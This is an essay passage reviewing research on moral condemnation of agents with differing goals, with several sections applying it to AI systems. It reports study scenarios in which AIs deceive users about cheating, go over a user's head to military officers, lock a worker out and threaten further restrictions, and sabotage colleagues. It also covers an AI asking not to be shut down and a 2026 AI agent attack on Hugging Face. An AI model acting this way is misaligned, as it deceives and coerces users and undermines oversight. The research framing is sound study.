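Participants in the fourth study also guessed how the parties saw each other. Reynolds (2022) explains in *We tend to see our political opponents as stupid rather than evil* that Republicans believed Democrats considered them equally stupid and evil, though Democrats considered them more stupid than evil. Both parties overestimated how negatively the other saw them. People who think that everyone demonises opponents may be making a similar mistake.

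Hartman and colleagues asked mostly about opponents in general. In PsyPost's *Democrats and Republicans see each other as more stupid than evil* (2022), the researchers caution that the difference may disappear or even reverse on particular issues. This seems likely for abortion, since someone who believes that it kills a child may find it hard to attribute an opponent's support for it to muddled thinking.

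### How different values can lead to blame

*Partisan Animosity as Blame* suggests how a disagreement about values can turn into moral condemnation. It draws on research in which liberals give more weight than conservatives to preventing harm and treating people fairly, while conservatives give more weight to loyalty, authority and purity. Liberals may therefore blame conservatives for lacking compassion, and conservatives may blame liberals for lacking respect for the nation. Both sides decide how much blame someone deserves in similar ways, such as by considering whether the person meant to do it.

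On this account, people condemn others for acts they themselves consider wrong, and different values matter because they affect which acts people consider wrong. Hardly any football fans would blame a neighbour for preferring gardening, even though her goals differ from theirs. The account is consistent with Brewer's view that differences become dangerous when a group thinks its own rules bind everyone.

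Condemnation can also make people less sympathetic. *Empathic Conservatives and Moralizing Liberals* reports that people felt less empathy for political opponents who were suffering, even when the suffering had nothing to do with politics. Dislike didn't fully explain this, and the belief that the opponents were immoral helped explain it. In the first study, the effect came mainly from liberals, but the study was too small to establish that liberals and conservatives differed.

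People also exaggerate how different their opponents' goals are. According to *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives*, each side underestimates how much the other shares its values and overestimates how strongly typical members of its own side hold them. Some of the difference in goals may therefore be imaginary, and hostility could be one reason people imagine it. The commenter assumes instead that people notice a real difference and then condemn it.

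### A disagreement with a pentagon-maker

Democrats and Republicans still share most of their values, and people may react quite differently to someone whose way of life is much stranger to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experimental Moral Philosophy* retells a story from which Herodotus concluded that custom is king. The Persian emperor Darius asked some Greeks what he would have to pay them to eat their dead fathers, and they answered that no price would be enough. He then asked some Indians what it would take to make them burn theirs, and they begged him not to speak of anything so horrible.

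People in modern experiments often seem less willing to treat morality as a matter of custom. Geoffrey Goodwin and John Darley (2008) asked participants whether they agreed with a range of moral statements, such as that it is wrong to discriminate deliberately against someone because of race. They then told participants that someone else had given the opposite answer, and 70 per cent said that the other person was surely mistaken.

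Sarkissian, Park and colleagues (2011), in *Folk Moral Relativism*, suspected that people in such studies were imagining someone much like themselves. They compared this to how Americans might say that anyone who denies that January is a winter month is wrong, but reconsider if someone mentions Australia.

To test this idea, they asked 223 students at a New York college to consider two crimes. In one, a man called Horace kills his youngest child because he finds the child extremely unattractive. In the other, Dylan tests a new knife by stabbing a random passer-by. A classmate thinks the act is wrong, and someone else thinks it is permissible. Depending on the version, the other person was:

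- Sam, an ordinary student at the same college
- a Mamilon, a member of an isolated warrior tribe in the Amazon
- a Pentar, an alien with no interest in love or friendship, whose main goal is to increase the number of equilateral pentagons in the universe.

The Pentar closely resembles the paperclip maximiser. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that at least one of the two judges must be wrong. The average was 5.4 for Sam, 4.4 for the Mamilon and 3.2 for the Pentar. The stranger the being, the more willing participants were to accept that it and their classmate could both be right.

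Sarkissian and colleagues ran further experiments to rule out other explanations:

- American students might simply have thought it rude to criticise another culture. But 151 students in Singapore showed the same pattern, though more weakly.
- Participants might not have realised that they were applying different standards. But when 61 students judged Sam, the Mamilon and the Pentar side by side, their averages still fell from 5.2 to 4.3 to 3.7.
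- Participants might have held foreigners to a lower standard of conduct. But making the criminal Algerian instead of American had little effect on the answers.
- Participants might have thought that all opinions are equally valid. But when a classmate and a Mamilon disagreed about whether Napoleon rode into battle on a horse or flew there in a helicopter, participants were much more likely to say that one of them had to be wrong.

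In the last experiment, participants judged the truth of an opinion separately from the reasons for holding it. They tended to deny that either the classmate or the Mamilon had to be wrong about a moral question, with an average of 2.9. They were more willing to say that at least one of them must lack a good reason for his view, with an average of 4.4. So participants who accepted that both moral views might be true did not necessarily respect the thinking behind both.

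### Whether the alien understood the stabbing

*Folk Moral Objectivism* (Sousa, Allard and colleagues, 2021) proposed a different explanation, that participants might have assumed the Mamilon and the Pentar had misunderstood what happened. A Mamilon who heard about a stabbing might take it for a ritual that the victim had agreed to. He and the classmate would then be judging different acts, so both could be right even if there is only one moral truth.

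Sousa and colleagues first repeated the experiment with 610 American adults and found the same pattern, with averages of 5.8, 4.9 and 4.3. They also asked participants whether they had assumed the second judge understood that the victim did not want to be harmed. Agreement fell in the same order, from 5.7 for the student to 4.5 for the Mamilon and 3.4 for the Pentar.

These assumptions explained only part of the result, however. Participants who thought that the second judge understood the victim's wishes were more likely to say that someone must be wrong. But when Sousa and colleagues controlled for this and a related assumption, the gap between the student and the Pentar shrank only from about 1.5 points to 1.1. Participants may have assumed other misunderstandings that the questions did not cover, or some may have believed that moral truth depends on who is judging.

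The researchers then rewrote the stories to leave less room for misunderstanding. The child was now healthy, and the person stabbed was innocent and unwilling. The researchers also asked participants to choose between three answers: only the American who condemned the act was correct, both judges were correct, or there was no truth of the matter.

In a further experiment, they varied what the alien could feel and understand. The table shows how many participants in the two experiments said that only the American was correct.

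| Who thought the act was not wrong | Only the American is correct |
|---|---|
| *First experiment (244 people)* | |
| Another American | 82% |
| A Mamilon | 74% |
| An alien that feels no love, friendship, pleasure or pain | 53% |
| *Second experiment (238 people)* | |
| An alien that has these feelings and understands that people don't want to be stabbed | 74% |
| An alien that lacks these feelings but understands that people don't want to be stabbed | 70% |
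| An alien that lacks both the feelings and the understanding | 48% |

Participants' answers depended little on whether the alien could feel pain, but a great deal on whether it understood that people find being stabbed painful and undesirable. When it did understand, about as many participants called it mistaken as had called a fellow participant mistaken in Goodwin and Darley's study. The second experiment had no American judge for comparison, so it doesn't show that people treat such an alien exactly as they would treat one of their own. Even when the alien understood, more than a quarter of participants did not answer that only the American was correct.

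Sousa and colleagues think that people see a harmful act as objectively wrong when they consider it unjust, whatever the local customs. In one experiment, they told some participants about Baako, who belongs to a people called the Mamilons and suffocates his child. They then asked whether an outsider was right to call this inherently wrong. When the child was healthy and Baako merely found it unattractive, 92 per cent said yes. When the child had a deadly, contagious disease and was unlikely to survive, only 37 per cent did. The Mamilons accepted the killing in both stories, so participants were not condemning Baako just because his people's values differed from their own.

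### Mistaken or evil

Both groups of researchers measured whether participants thought the Pentar was mistaken, not whether they thought it was evil. Calling someone mistaken is a much weaker criticism. A person can be sure that a friend is wrong about abortion or eating meat and remain fond of her. Someone can also believe that an opposing moral view is as true as their own and still fear or fight a person who holds it.

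Still, if people saw other goals as evil by definition, it would be odd for them to be more willing to say that the other party might be right when its goals were more alien. Sousa and colleagues' explanation does not resolve this problem for the commenter's claim, because if participants assumed that the Pentar had misunderstood, they were giving the benefit of the doubt to a being with utterly foreign goals.

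The alien that understands pain and still approves of the stabbing comes closer to the usual meaning of "evil", since it knows what the victim suffers and doesn't mind. Most participants said it was mistaken, and they might also have called it evil if asked. But they could have been reacting to its approval of the stabbing rather than its other goals, because every judge in these experiments who disagreed with the American also approved of a killing or a stabbing. A better test of the commenter's claim would include a Pentar that wanted only pentagons but was as shocked by the stabbing as everyone else.

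## How people judge AI systems that act against their wishes or values

Many people use AI systems that sometimes refuse a request, mislead them or overrule them. Researchers can therefore study how people judge real agents that don't do what they want, as well as imaginary ones like the Pentars.

### Machines that don't do their job

In *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior*, Banks (2025) interviewed 28 people about language models, none of them AI experts. Only about a third mentioned anything bad when the questions were general. When Banks asked directly how these systems could be bad, all but two people gave an example, most often that the systems produce false information. Fears that AI might get out of control came up much less often.

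Banks then showed the participants seven invented conversations in which an AI violates a moral value, such as fairness or loyalty, and asked whether its behaviour was good or bad.

| What the AI did | Called it bad (of 28) | Most frequent complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Told a user who wanted a confidence boost that they might be a flop | 16 | It hurt the user |
| Won a coin-toss game three times in a row and denied cheating | 20 | It tricked the user |
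| Sent military advice to senior officers over the user's head | 20 | It acted without permission |
| Revealed that it used the user's chats to improve itself and make more profit | 6 | It had not asked for consent |
| Urged a user to write a paper without logic or order | 25 | It argued and forced its ideas on the user |
| Locked a worker out of leisure activities for 48 hours | 21 | It dominated the worker |
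| Invented holiday attractions in Hawaii, including flying dogs | 15 | It got the facts wrong |

The AI that locks the worker out conflicts most clearly with its user's goals. The worker asks it for entertainment, but it decides that the worker must meet a deadline, disables everything on the computer that isn't for work, and threatens further restrictions if the worker tries to override it.

Participants complained most often that the AI dominated the worker or the situation (31 mentions). They also complained that it took powers no tool should have (19), was pushy, threatening or otherwise antisocial (16), and didn't do what the worker had asked (16). In some of the remarks about its antisocial manner, participants called it evil or wicked, a description that Banks does not list for any other scenario. The seven undecided participants mostly wanted to know whether the worker or a manager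 had asked for the restrictions, so the AI's authority to act mattered to them as well as its disagreement with the worker.

Almost everyone condemned the advice about writing a paper, though it did little damage. Participants complained that the AI argued with the user or ignored them (36 mentions), was no help (27), was broken, hacked or badly trained (13), and made no sense (12). They mostly saw it as a bad tool rather than as an AI with unusual values, even though it calls logical consistency "a prison". Many said they would just use another model.

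By contrast, only six participants called it bad when the AI revealed that it had been using the chats for "a broader agenda". This AI is misaligned with the user in the ordinary sense, because it serves ends the user did not choose. But most participants had mixed feelings about it, and six thought it was behaving well. Some said the user should have known.

Banks concludes that two complaints recur in nearly every scenario, that the AI fails to perform and that it is socially out of step, for instance rude or insincere. The scenarios partly explain the first complaint, since the AI does not deliver what the user asked for in five of the seven. The AI that used the chats for profit did answer the user's question, and participants judged it the most leniently. Banks analysed the interviews alone, and the participants leaned to the political left, so other people might see these cases differently.

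### Sharing the blame with a machine

When Banks asked what was bad about AI, 17 participants also said that people use it badly. Some blamed the programmers, or the user for not walking away. Managers also seem to blame people. Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?* reports a Wharton School survey of more than 1,000 business leaders. About a quarter blamed a serious error on the employee who used the AI, about a quarter on that employee's manager, and about a quarter on the company's risk team. About 10 per cent blamed the AI's supplier. These answers are all about people and companies, so they don't show how many managers would have blamed the AI itself.

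Studies have reached different conclusions about whether people blame machines more than humans. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) describes one in which 248 people blamed a self-driving car more than a human driver for the same accident. In another, 513 people read about decisions that put others at risk, and when harm resulted, they blamed an AI less than a human or a corporation.

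People may also blame a machine more or less depending on whose conduct they are judging. Dong and Bocian tested this in three preregistered experiments with a total of 1,259 participants, using cases where a person and an AI were both involved in wrongdoing.

In the first experiment, 391 Americans imagined that a self-driving Tesla belonged to them or to someone called Alex. In one story, the owner chose the "Assertive" driving style and the car hit a pedestrian. In the other, the owner chose "Chill" and the car stopped in time. On a scale from −50 to 50, participants rated themselves an average of −32.6 for the accident and rated Alex −36.0.

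They also thought the car had more agency, such as an ability to sense its surroundings, when it was theirs (an average of 3.9 out of 7, compared with 3.5 when it wasn't). But they rated the car only once, after reading both stories, so the difference might have nothing to do with wanting an excuse for the accident.

The second experiment tested that explanation more directly. The researchers asked 587 people to imagine that they, or someone called Riley, had $10 to share with a stranger and consulted Delphi, an AI system that gives moral advice. When the story ended with a selfish split of $8 to $2, the verdict depended on what Delphi had said:

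| Delphi's opinion of the selfish split | Judgement of oneself | Judgement of Riley |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical | −11.6 | −20.8 |
| Unethical | −18.2 | −12.9 |

When the AI approved, participants treated its approval as an excuse for themselves but not for Riley. When it disapproved, they judged themselves more harshly than Riley, which Dong and Bocian had not expected. The AI's condemnation did not make them defensive, but they may have found it easy to accept because they had only imagined making the selfish choice and might never have made it.

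In the third experiment, 281 participants showed similar favouritism towards their own sex. When Delphi had approved of the selfish split, they gave a person of their own sex an average of −0.5 and a person of the other sex −7.6. When the story did not mention an AI, the averages were −9.9 and −8.6.

These results show that self-interest affects judgements involving AI, but the AI's role is closer to an accomplice's than an enemy's. People who want an excuse have a reason to say that the machine shares responsibility, but no reason to say that its goals differed from theirs.

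### Cars that people approve of but won't buy

Many people approve of machines whose principles could lead them to sacrifice those same people, so they do not equate the good with what they want. Dong and Bocian recount research by Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan (2016) on self-driving cars that have to choose between their passengers and a larger number of pedestrians. Participants believed that the cars should do what is best overall, even if that meant sacrificing the passengers, but they were unwilling to buy such a car themselves.

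In terms of the four judgements that lead from "different" to "evil", these participants accepted that the car's success might be bad for them but still thought its goal was good. They didn't want to ride in the car, but they couldn't condemn it or its makers for having the wrong values.

Moral approval can also shift with a person's position. In a later study that Dong and Bocian cite, people who imagined being in the car chose to harm the pedestrian more often than people who imagined being the pedestrian, and found that choice more acceptable. They also found it more acceptable in a self-driving car than in an ordinary one, perhaps because they could assign some of the responsibility to the car. People therefore seem able to recognise a fair rule when they consider all cars, but bend it when they imagine themselves in a particular position, as Smith would have expected.

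People react similarly to algorithms that make decisions about them. Ruotong Wang, Maxwell Harper and Haiyi Zhu (2020) asked workers on an online platform about an algorithm that decides who gets a valuable qualification. The workers rated it fairer when it decided in their favour, and this affected their ratings more than whether it was described as very biased against certain groups of people.

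Part of that effect may be reasonable, since workers who are confident that they are good at the job have some evidence that an algorithm that rejects them is inaccurate. But whether the algorithm accepted or rejected them should hardly have mattered more than a direct statement that it was biased. Of the experiments on machines, Wang, Harper and Zhu's is the closest to the one on library fines. In both, people judged a decision by what it gave them, though calling an algorithm unfair is much milder than calling it evil.

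Machines can also be less threatening rivals than people. Dong and Bocian mention research on job losses in which participants preferred that other people lose their jobs to humans rather than robots, but were more willing to accept a robot as their own replacement. Being worse than a robot hurt their self-esteem less than being worse than another person.

### Chatbots with other political and moral values

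A political slant is probably the most familiar way a chatbot's apparent values can differ from its user's. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall (2025) had about 10,000 Americans rate answers that leading language models gave to political questions. Republicans and Democrats both saw a left-wing slant in most of the models, though Republicans thought it was stronger. When the researchers prompted the models to be neutral, participants saw less slant.

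Many Democrats noticed the slant in answers that leaned their way, although naive realism predicts that they would see those answers as simply correct. Republicans may have reacted more strongly because of their own position, or because they paid closer attention to answers they disagreed with. Either way, participants were judging whether the answers favoured one side, and a person can call a newspaper slanted without thinking its editors are evil.

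Simon Myers and Jim Everett (2025) ran four preregistered studies, with 2,604 participants, on how people see human and AI moral advisers. Some advisers gave utilitarian advice, which allows harming one person if doing so produces more good overall. Participants trusted AI advisers less than human ones, and they distrusted utilitarian advice from both.

Participants also expected AI advisers to be utilitarian. Even when they agreed with an AI's advice, they expected to disagree with it in future more often than with a human. This comes closer than most findings to Hanson's claim that people treat AI as alien, since participants assumed a difference in values before seeing one.

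But distrusting an adviser is different from condemning it. People have good reason to be wary of anyone who would sacrifice one patient to save five, because they might be the one. They would also be wary of a human surgeon with the same principles, and Myers and Everett found that participants did distrust utilitarian human advisers. If a difference in values were enough to make an agent seem evil, participants would presumably have thought very badly of those advisers too, but distrust of their advice doesn't show that they did.

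### An agent with nothing to gain

People may also hesitate to call an AI evil because they doubt that it wants anything. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) reports a study in which participants rated 14 AI systems and 12 other entities. They credited the AIs with a low to moderate ability to think and act, and with hardly any ability to feel. They rated the AIs' moral agency, roughly the capacity to do right and wrong, higher than either. People therefore seem willing to say that an AI did wrong while doubting that it has much of a mind, but they would normally have to credit it with more of one before calling it evil.

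In some roles, people prefer an agent without desires. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments on companies that put either an AI or a human in charge of enforcing ethical rules, such as a ban on forced labour. In one experiment, 299 people read about a bank that paid its executives according to its profits. They suspected the AI of ulterior motives less than the human (3.02 against 4.36 out of 7) and rated the bank higher when it used the AI (5.24 against 4.21).

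The comparison wasn't quite even, since the executives, unlike the AI, stood to earn more if they relaxed the rules. In most of the other experiments, the researchers measured whether people would buy the company's shoes, milk or T-shirts, which is only indirect evidence of trust in the AI.

Another experiment showed how easily people abandon the assumption that an AI has no motives. The researchers told some of the 601 participants that the AI or the human had previously put profit before ethics. Average suspicion of the AI rose from 2.89 to 4.84, above the midpoint of the scale, and suspicion of the human rose from 3.64 to 5.34.

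Nyilasy and colleagues had predicted that this information would remove the AI's advantage, but people remained about 0.3 points more willing to buy the shoes if an AI enforced the rules. The lack of ulterior motives may therefore not explain the preference. But participants did judge the AI by its record, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed view of machines as innocent or malevolent.

The last experiment compared enforcing rules with choosing them. The researchers asked 302 people whether an AI called Evalu8 or a human called Everett would produce more ethical results, on a scale from 0 (entirely the human) to 100 (entirely the AI). The average was 46.9 when the company had already adopted outside standards, and 34.5 when someone had to decide the standards. The share of participants who explained their answer by saying that moral questions need a human being rose from 33 per cent in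 the first case to 52 per cent in the second.

On average, participants slightly preferred the human even for enforcing the rules, and they were more reluctant to let the AI choose the rules. People can accept an AI that acts on human values but still object to one that supplies its own. The reluctance to let the AI choose fits with Myers and Everett's finding that people expect an AI's moral views to differ from their own.

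### When one AI behaves badly

If people see AIs as an out-group, they might hold one AI's misconduct against all the others. Manoli and colleagues tested this with a story about a workplace assistant, which was either a human or a chatbot. In one version, the assistant installs malicious software to use the damage as an excuse for falling behind, and its colleagues get into trouble. In the other, it installs ordinary software in the approved way. Participants rated how likely the assistant and its group were to do various good and bad things, and how much moral concern they deserved.

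In the first experiment, with 720 people, the assistants in the group were either all humans or all chatbots. The sabotage lowered participants' opinion of the assistant and of its whole group, and the effect on the group was about the same for humans and chatbots. In the second experiment, with 684 people, the assistant had a name, Ezal, and the group was all humans or all AIs. This time an AI's sabotage affected participants' opinion of AIs in general, but a human's sabotage did not affect their opinion of humans in general.

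Manoli and colleagues suggest that people may see AIs as more alike because AIs are an out-group. A simpler explanation is that participants know themselves and hundreds of other people, so one dishonest human assistant gives them almost no new evidence about people in general. They know far less about AIs, and many AI products run on the same few models, so one system's behaviour can be evidence about others.

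Other research that Manoli and colleagues cite supports this explanation. In 13 experiments, more than 3,000 people read about mistakes in running government welfare programmes. They generalised from one AI's mistake to other AIs more than from one person's mistake to other people. Moral hostility can hardly explain this, because the mistakes were not moral.

In the first experiment, participants thought worse of the chatbot than of the human who had done the same thing, but in the second they thought worse of the human. The experiments are therefore better evidence that people lump AIs together than that people think AIs are wicked. Because the assistant had sabotaged its colleagues' work, the experiments show how far condemnation spreads after a clear wrong, but not whether a difference in goals alone would provoke it.

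### An AI that asks to keep running

If a machine wants to stay on and its owner wants to switch it off, their goals conflict. *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 589 Americans that included cases like this. Each participant rated 12 of 100 ways to use or treat AI. Participants considered thanking an AI assistant the most acceptable. They also found it acceptable to shut down an AI that says it is conscious and asks to go on existing.

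Eriksson and colleagues could very accurately predict how acceptable each item would be from how many people ticked each of five descriptions: risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest, unnatural, and likely to reduce accountability. They chose these five from 12 candidates because these descriptions had best predicted people's answers in an earlier survey. "Unnatural" offers some support for Hanson's idea that people recoil from AI because it is strange. The other descriptions concern what using AI does to people.

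The participants sided with the owner against the machine, but they were judging the owner's act and could approve of it without thinking badly of the AI. They may not have believed its claim to be conscious, and they may also think a human's wishes should come first anyway. In a 2023 survey that Eriksson and colleagues cite, 71 per cent of Americans said AIs with feelings would deserve respectful treatment, while 85 per cent said AIs should be subservient to humans. That is a strong preference for one's own side, but like the attachment Brewer described, it doesn't require hostility. People might respond much more coldly to an AI that refused to be subservient, as they did to the one that locked out the worker.

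### Public reactions to the incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, giving Americans a real case of AI systems acting against their makers' wishes. Several pollsters asked about AI soon afterwards.

*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, a Quinnipiac University Poll (30 September 2026), found that 73 per cent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. When asked which worried them more, 52 per cent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent chose AI agents acting on their own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also reports that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and that even more worry about people misusing AI.

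Many of those polled distrusted the companies, which suggests that the public, like Banks's participants, looks for the people behind an AI system. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September. In it, 73 per cent worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 per cent thought it would be good to slow down AI development.

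Public opinion of AI also changed little. In the Reuters/Ipsos polls, the share of people who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36 per cent in August to 39 per cent in September, a change that could easily be due to chance. Quinnipiac found that 53 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, almost the same as in March, before the attack. Many people were already worried about AI, and their worries included jobs and misinformation as well as rogue agents.

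Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports a poll by the AP-NORC research centre in which eight in ten Americans wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control. About as many wanted it to protect workers. KSAT's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) quotes one respondent, Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver. He mentioned *The Terminator*, in which "the robots came back and killed everybody", and said that people relate to it. But he was most concerned that self-driving trucks would take his job. Being replaced would be bad for him, as he sees it, even though the truck would not intend any harm.

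These polls measured fear, trust and support for regulation. A person who wants strict control of AI might think it is evil, indifferent or just unreliable. Pollsters could have asked whether people thought the agents that attacked Hugging Face meant to do harm, which would have been more useful here than another measure of concern.

### An experiment that would test the claim

None of these studies varied only how far an AI's goals were from the participant's and then asked whether the AI was evil. The AIs in the stories also failed at a task, hurt someone or broke a rule. Researchers could use a game based on Anna and Ben's stream to separate the effect of differing goals from the effects of failure, harm and rule-breaking.

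The researchers would toss a coin to decide which of the two farms each participant ran, so that nobody's goal would reflect values they already held. An AI would control the sluice and announce one of three goals: to save the participant's harvest, to save the other farm's harvest, or to fill as many five-sided ponds as possible. In every version it would be honest, obey the same rules and let people switch it off.

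A lottery would then decide the rainfall. In a wet year, both farms would have plenty of water whatever the AI's goal, so the results would show the effect of a difference in goals when it does the participant no harm. In a dry year, the participant's crops would fail even if the AI had tried to save them, so the results would show whether people condemn an AI with other goals more than a friendly one after the same loss. Half of the participants would instead deal with a human sluice keeper with one of the same three goals, which makes 12 versions in all.

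Participants would make each of the four judgements separately, from "its goal differs from mine" to "it is evil". They should also be able to say that the AI system was mistaken or faulty. Otherwise, someone who thought it was broken might express this as moral criticism.

The experiment would need about 4,800 people, 400 in each version, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, which is within the range of the self-interest bias in large samples. The number needed in each group is roughly 16/*d*², where *d* is the difference in standard deviations.

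If the commenter is right, participants will rate the pond-filling AI as more evil than the friendly one even in wet years. If people condemn other goals only when they feel threatened, the difference will appear only in dry years. If Banks's participants are typical, many people will call an AI that wants five-sided ponds faulty. If participants condemn the AI more than a human sluice keeper who wants the same ponds, that will be better evidence for Hanson's charge of prejudice than the conversations he relied on.

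## Whether an agent with other values could be right, and how to tell

Suppose the experiment showed that people condemn an AI merely for wanting five-sided ponds. Their judgment would be unfair, but it could still be correct, because ponds might be a worse goal than a harvest. An agent with strange goals can also be right. To find out who is right, someone has to compare the goals themselves.

### What people would do with obedient machines

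Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, shares the LessWrong commenter's doubts about human goals but states them more soberly. He calls an AI "aligned" if it tries to do what people want, and he predicts that people will mostly want it to serve themselves. In 2019, gifts and charity made up only about 3.1 per cent of the typical American household's spending. Barnett argues that aligned AI would in effect make people much richer, and that people are already many times richer than their ancestors but have not become selfless. Companies could build benevolent AIs instead, but he thinks few customers would want one, just as few employers would hire someone who worked for humanity as a whole.

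Barnett worries mainly about beings other than humans. Most people eat meat, even though many dislike the suffering it causes. If AIs that could suffer were more productive or easier to train, people might accept their suffering too. He concludes that solving alignment could do more harm than good, though he adds that unaligned AIs might have preferences we would find even worse.

Readers of Barnett's post raised several objections. One thought that once everyone was rich enough, people's selfish desires would be satisfied and moral aims, which can always use more resources, would take over. Barnett replied that people have not obviously given away a larger share of their wealth as they have grown richer. Another reader expected people to buy AIs that held them to their better intentions, such as one that tricked them into keeping to an exercise plan. A third thought that arguing about human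 values missed the main concern, that AI might dominate humans as humans dominate animals.

Household budgets are a rough guide to what people value, since they don't show how people vote or whom they help for free. But Barnett needs only the claim that people often put their own comfort before the welfare of others, which is hard to deny. This is a good reason not to equate alignment with a good outcome, though it gives us no reason to expect anything better from an unaligned AI.

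In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Barnett argues that people expect little good from unaligned AIs because they picture a stereotype, the paperclip maximiser. If the AIs were conscious and had richer aims, a utilitarian who counted everyone's happiness equally might have no strong reason to prefer a future under human control. Barnett thinks alignment is more clearly worthwhile for anyone who cares especially about people alive today, because AIs that shared those people's preferences would probably keep them alive and improve their lives.

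### Which successors would be good enough

In a 2018 essay, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano called an unaligned AI a "good successor" if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of extinction and a 90 per cent chance of an aligned AI. If extinction has no value, a good successor must be worth more than 90 per cent as much as an aligned AI. He guessed that an unaligned AI flourishing on its own terms would recover about 25 per cent of the value lost by failing to align it, but he was very unsure and thought his estimate might fall to zero or rise above 90 per cent on further reflection.

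Christiano warns against confusing an AI whose welfare matters with an AI that wants good things. A tyrant's pain matters too, but that isn't a reason to let him rule. People who feel that we should be happy for our AI descendants, whatever they do, are usually comparing them to children. Christiano thinks it would be just as accurate to compare them to companies, such as an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe in pursuit of profit. He also fears that developers will be able to make AIs that are very good at evoking sympathy, so people may sympathize most with the wrong ones.

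He still thinks some unaligned AIs would be good successors, and gives a deliberately far-fetched example. People simulate an Earth-like world until a civilisation evolves there, and hand over the real world to it. Its members arose in much the same way as we did, so it is hard to say why their future should be worth less than ours, even though nobody designed them to do what humans want. To avoid rewarding ruthless civilisations, people would first test whether this one would make the same offer to another civilisation.

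A reader objected that anyone who would hand the universe to this civilisation must expect it to share many of our values, which would make it aligned. The disagreement is partly about the word "aligned", which Christiano uses to mean trying to do what an AI's operators want. But the reader is right that Christiano has to use his own values to recognise a good successor. He would still prefer an aligned AI to one that was probably a good successor, because people could then keep thinking about what they want before making a decision they can't reverse.

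### Doubts about where human values came from

Human values might be a poor standard because of how people acquired them. Evolution casts doubt on Ben's condemnation of Anna, and it may cast doubt on people's values in general. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) compare values shaped by evolution to a belief that someone holds only because they took a pill. The belief may happen to be true, but the person has no good reason to hold it.

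Some philosophers apply this argument to all moral values, and others only to particular ones, such as the wish for retribution or the preference for our own species. Dale and Saad do not claim that any of these arguments succeeds, but they point out that even a doubtful one can reasonably make people less confident in their values, and so affect what they should want an AI to do.

This problem remains whether people have the AI follow their present preferences, the preferences they would have if they were well informed and reasoned well, the result of a vote, or a moral principle such as benefiting all sentient beings. For example, if people exclude digital minds from the vote only because their ancestors never had the chance to cooperate with such minds, the exclusion comes from a bias.

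The most ambitious version of the argument does not help the commenter, because it would undermine compassion as much as greed, and the commenter relies on compassion to condemn human goals. Dale and Saad add that if our values were deeply and incurably mistaken, we could not sensibly tell an AI to follow the true morality, since choosing that instruction is also a value judgement. The narrower arguments are more useful because they leave us some values we can use to correct the others.

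A powerful AI might also come across these arguments and change its values. Dale and Saad think it should err towards changing them too little, because responding badly to such an argument could make a safe AI dangerous, while responding correctly would not make a dangerous one safe. They suggest giving power to a parliament of AIs with different moral outlooks, which could act only if most or all of them agreed.

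To test this, researchers could set up three copies of GPT-4, one as a utilitarian, one as a believer in strict moral rules and one as a defender of common sense. They would show the copies invented evidence that the belief that early death is bad is an evolutionary accident. The copies would then vote on whether to kill a person in return for a slightly larger budget, without knowing that the person does not exist. If killing required a unanimous vote, a single objection would prevent it.

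However, copies of one model may share the same blind spots. A body that seldom acts is also safe only if delay does little harm. A parliament like this would probably never let the commenter's superintelligence abolish borders, but it might also be slow to get food to hungry people.

### Better by whose standard

Christiano argues that a person who doubts her own values can't assume a more intelligent agent has better ones, because no law of nature makes greater intelligence bring greater goodness. It is also unclear how she would choose an agent to defer to. To judge that its values are better than hers, she needs a standard, and unless she borrows one from somebody else, it will be part of what she already values. If she gave up all her values, she would have no reason to choose a superintelligence that follows Jesus over one that maximises paperclips.

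If there are moral truths that do not depend on anyone's attitudes, "better" can mean closer to those truths. But someone comparing two agents would still have to work out which one was closer, and the mistaken agent could be just as clever and confident as the other.

She may also overcorrect for her bias, because she can know that she tends to favour whatever benefits her without knowing by how much. If she marks down every arrangement that suits her, she will reject fair ones, and if she assumes that any fear of an AI is prejudice, she will ignore good evidence that it is dangerous.

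### Whether warnings and explanations reduce the bias

Lu and colleagues tested two ways of reducing self-interest bias, one of which was education. In the experiment with tongue twisters, they told half of the 688 participants what the bias is and advised them to judge people by norms such as fairness. The other participants rated the unjust decider who helped them as more moral than the just one who cost them money. Those who got the advice rated the just decider slightly higher, 4.32 to 4.06, but the difference could be due to chance.

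The lesson stopped participants from preferring the unjust decider, which the researchers count as removing the bias. But by the lesson's standard of fairness, participants should have rated the just decider clearly higher, so it may not have made them fair.

The lesson also failed in a later experiment, in which 641 people read stories about wrongdoers. Participants whose interests the wrongdoing served rated the wrongdoer 3.04 on average, and the others 2.67. This gap is about as large as in similar experiments without a lesson. The failure is not conclusive, because a rough calculation suggests the experiment had only about an even chance of detecting the lesson's effect even if the lesson had removed the whole bias.

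Lu and colleagues think the difference may come from what people were judging. In the first experiment, one decider was just and the other unjust, so the advice to go by fairness helped people choose between them. Everyone in the later stories had acted unjustly, so the advice helped readers much less.

The other method was to make people answer for their judgements, and it never reduced their bias. In one experiment, participants knew they would have to give written reasons. In another, the researchers told them to expect a recorded interview, and in a third, the researchers told some participants to justify their judgements by norms of justice. The method failed even though most participants in the interview experiments believed they would have to explain themselves. Lu and colleagues suggest that people who expect to defend a judgement may just prepare better excuses for it. But the participants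 were anonymous and online, and they might have taken more care in front of an employer or a court.

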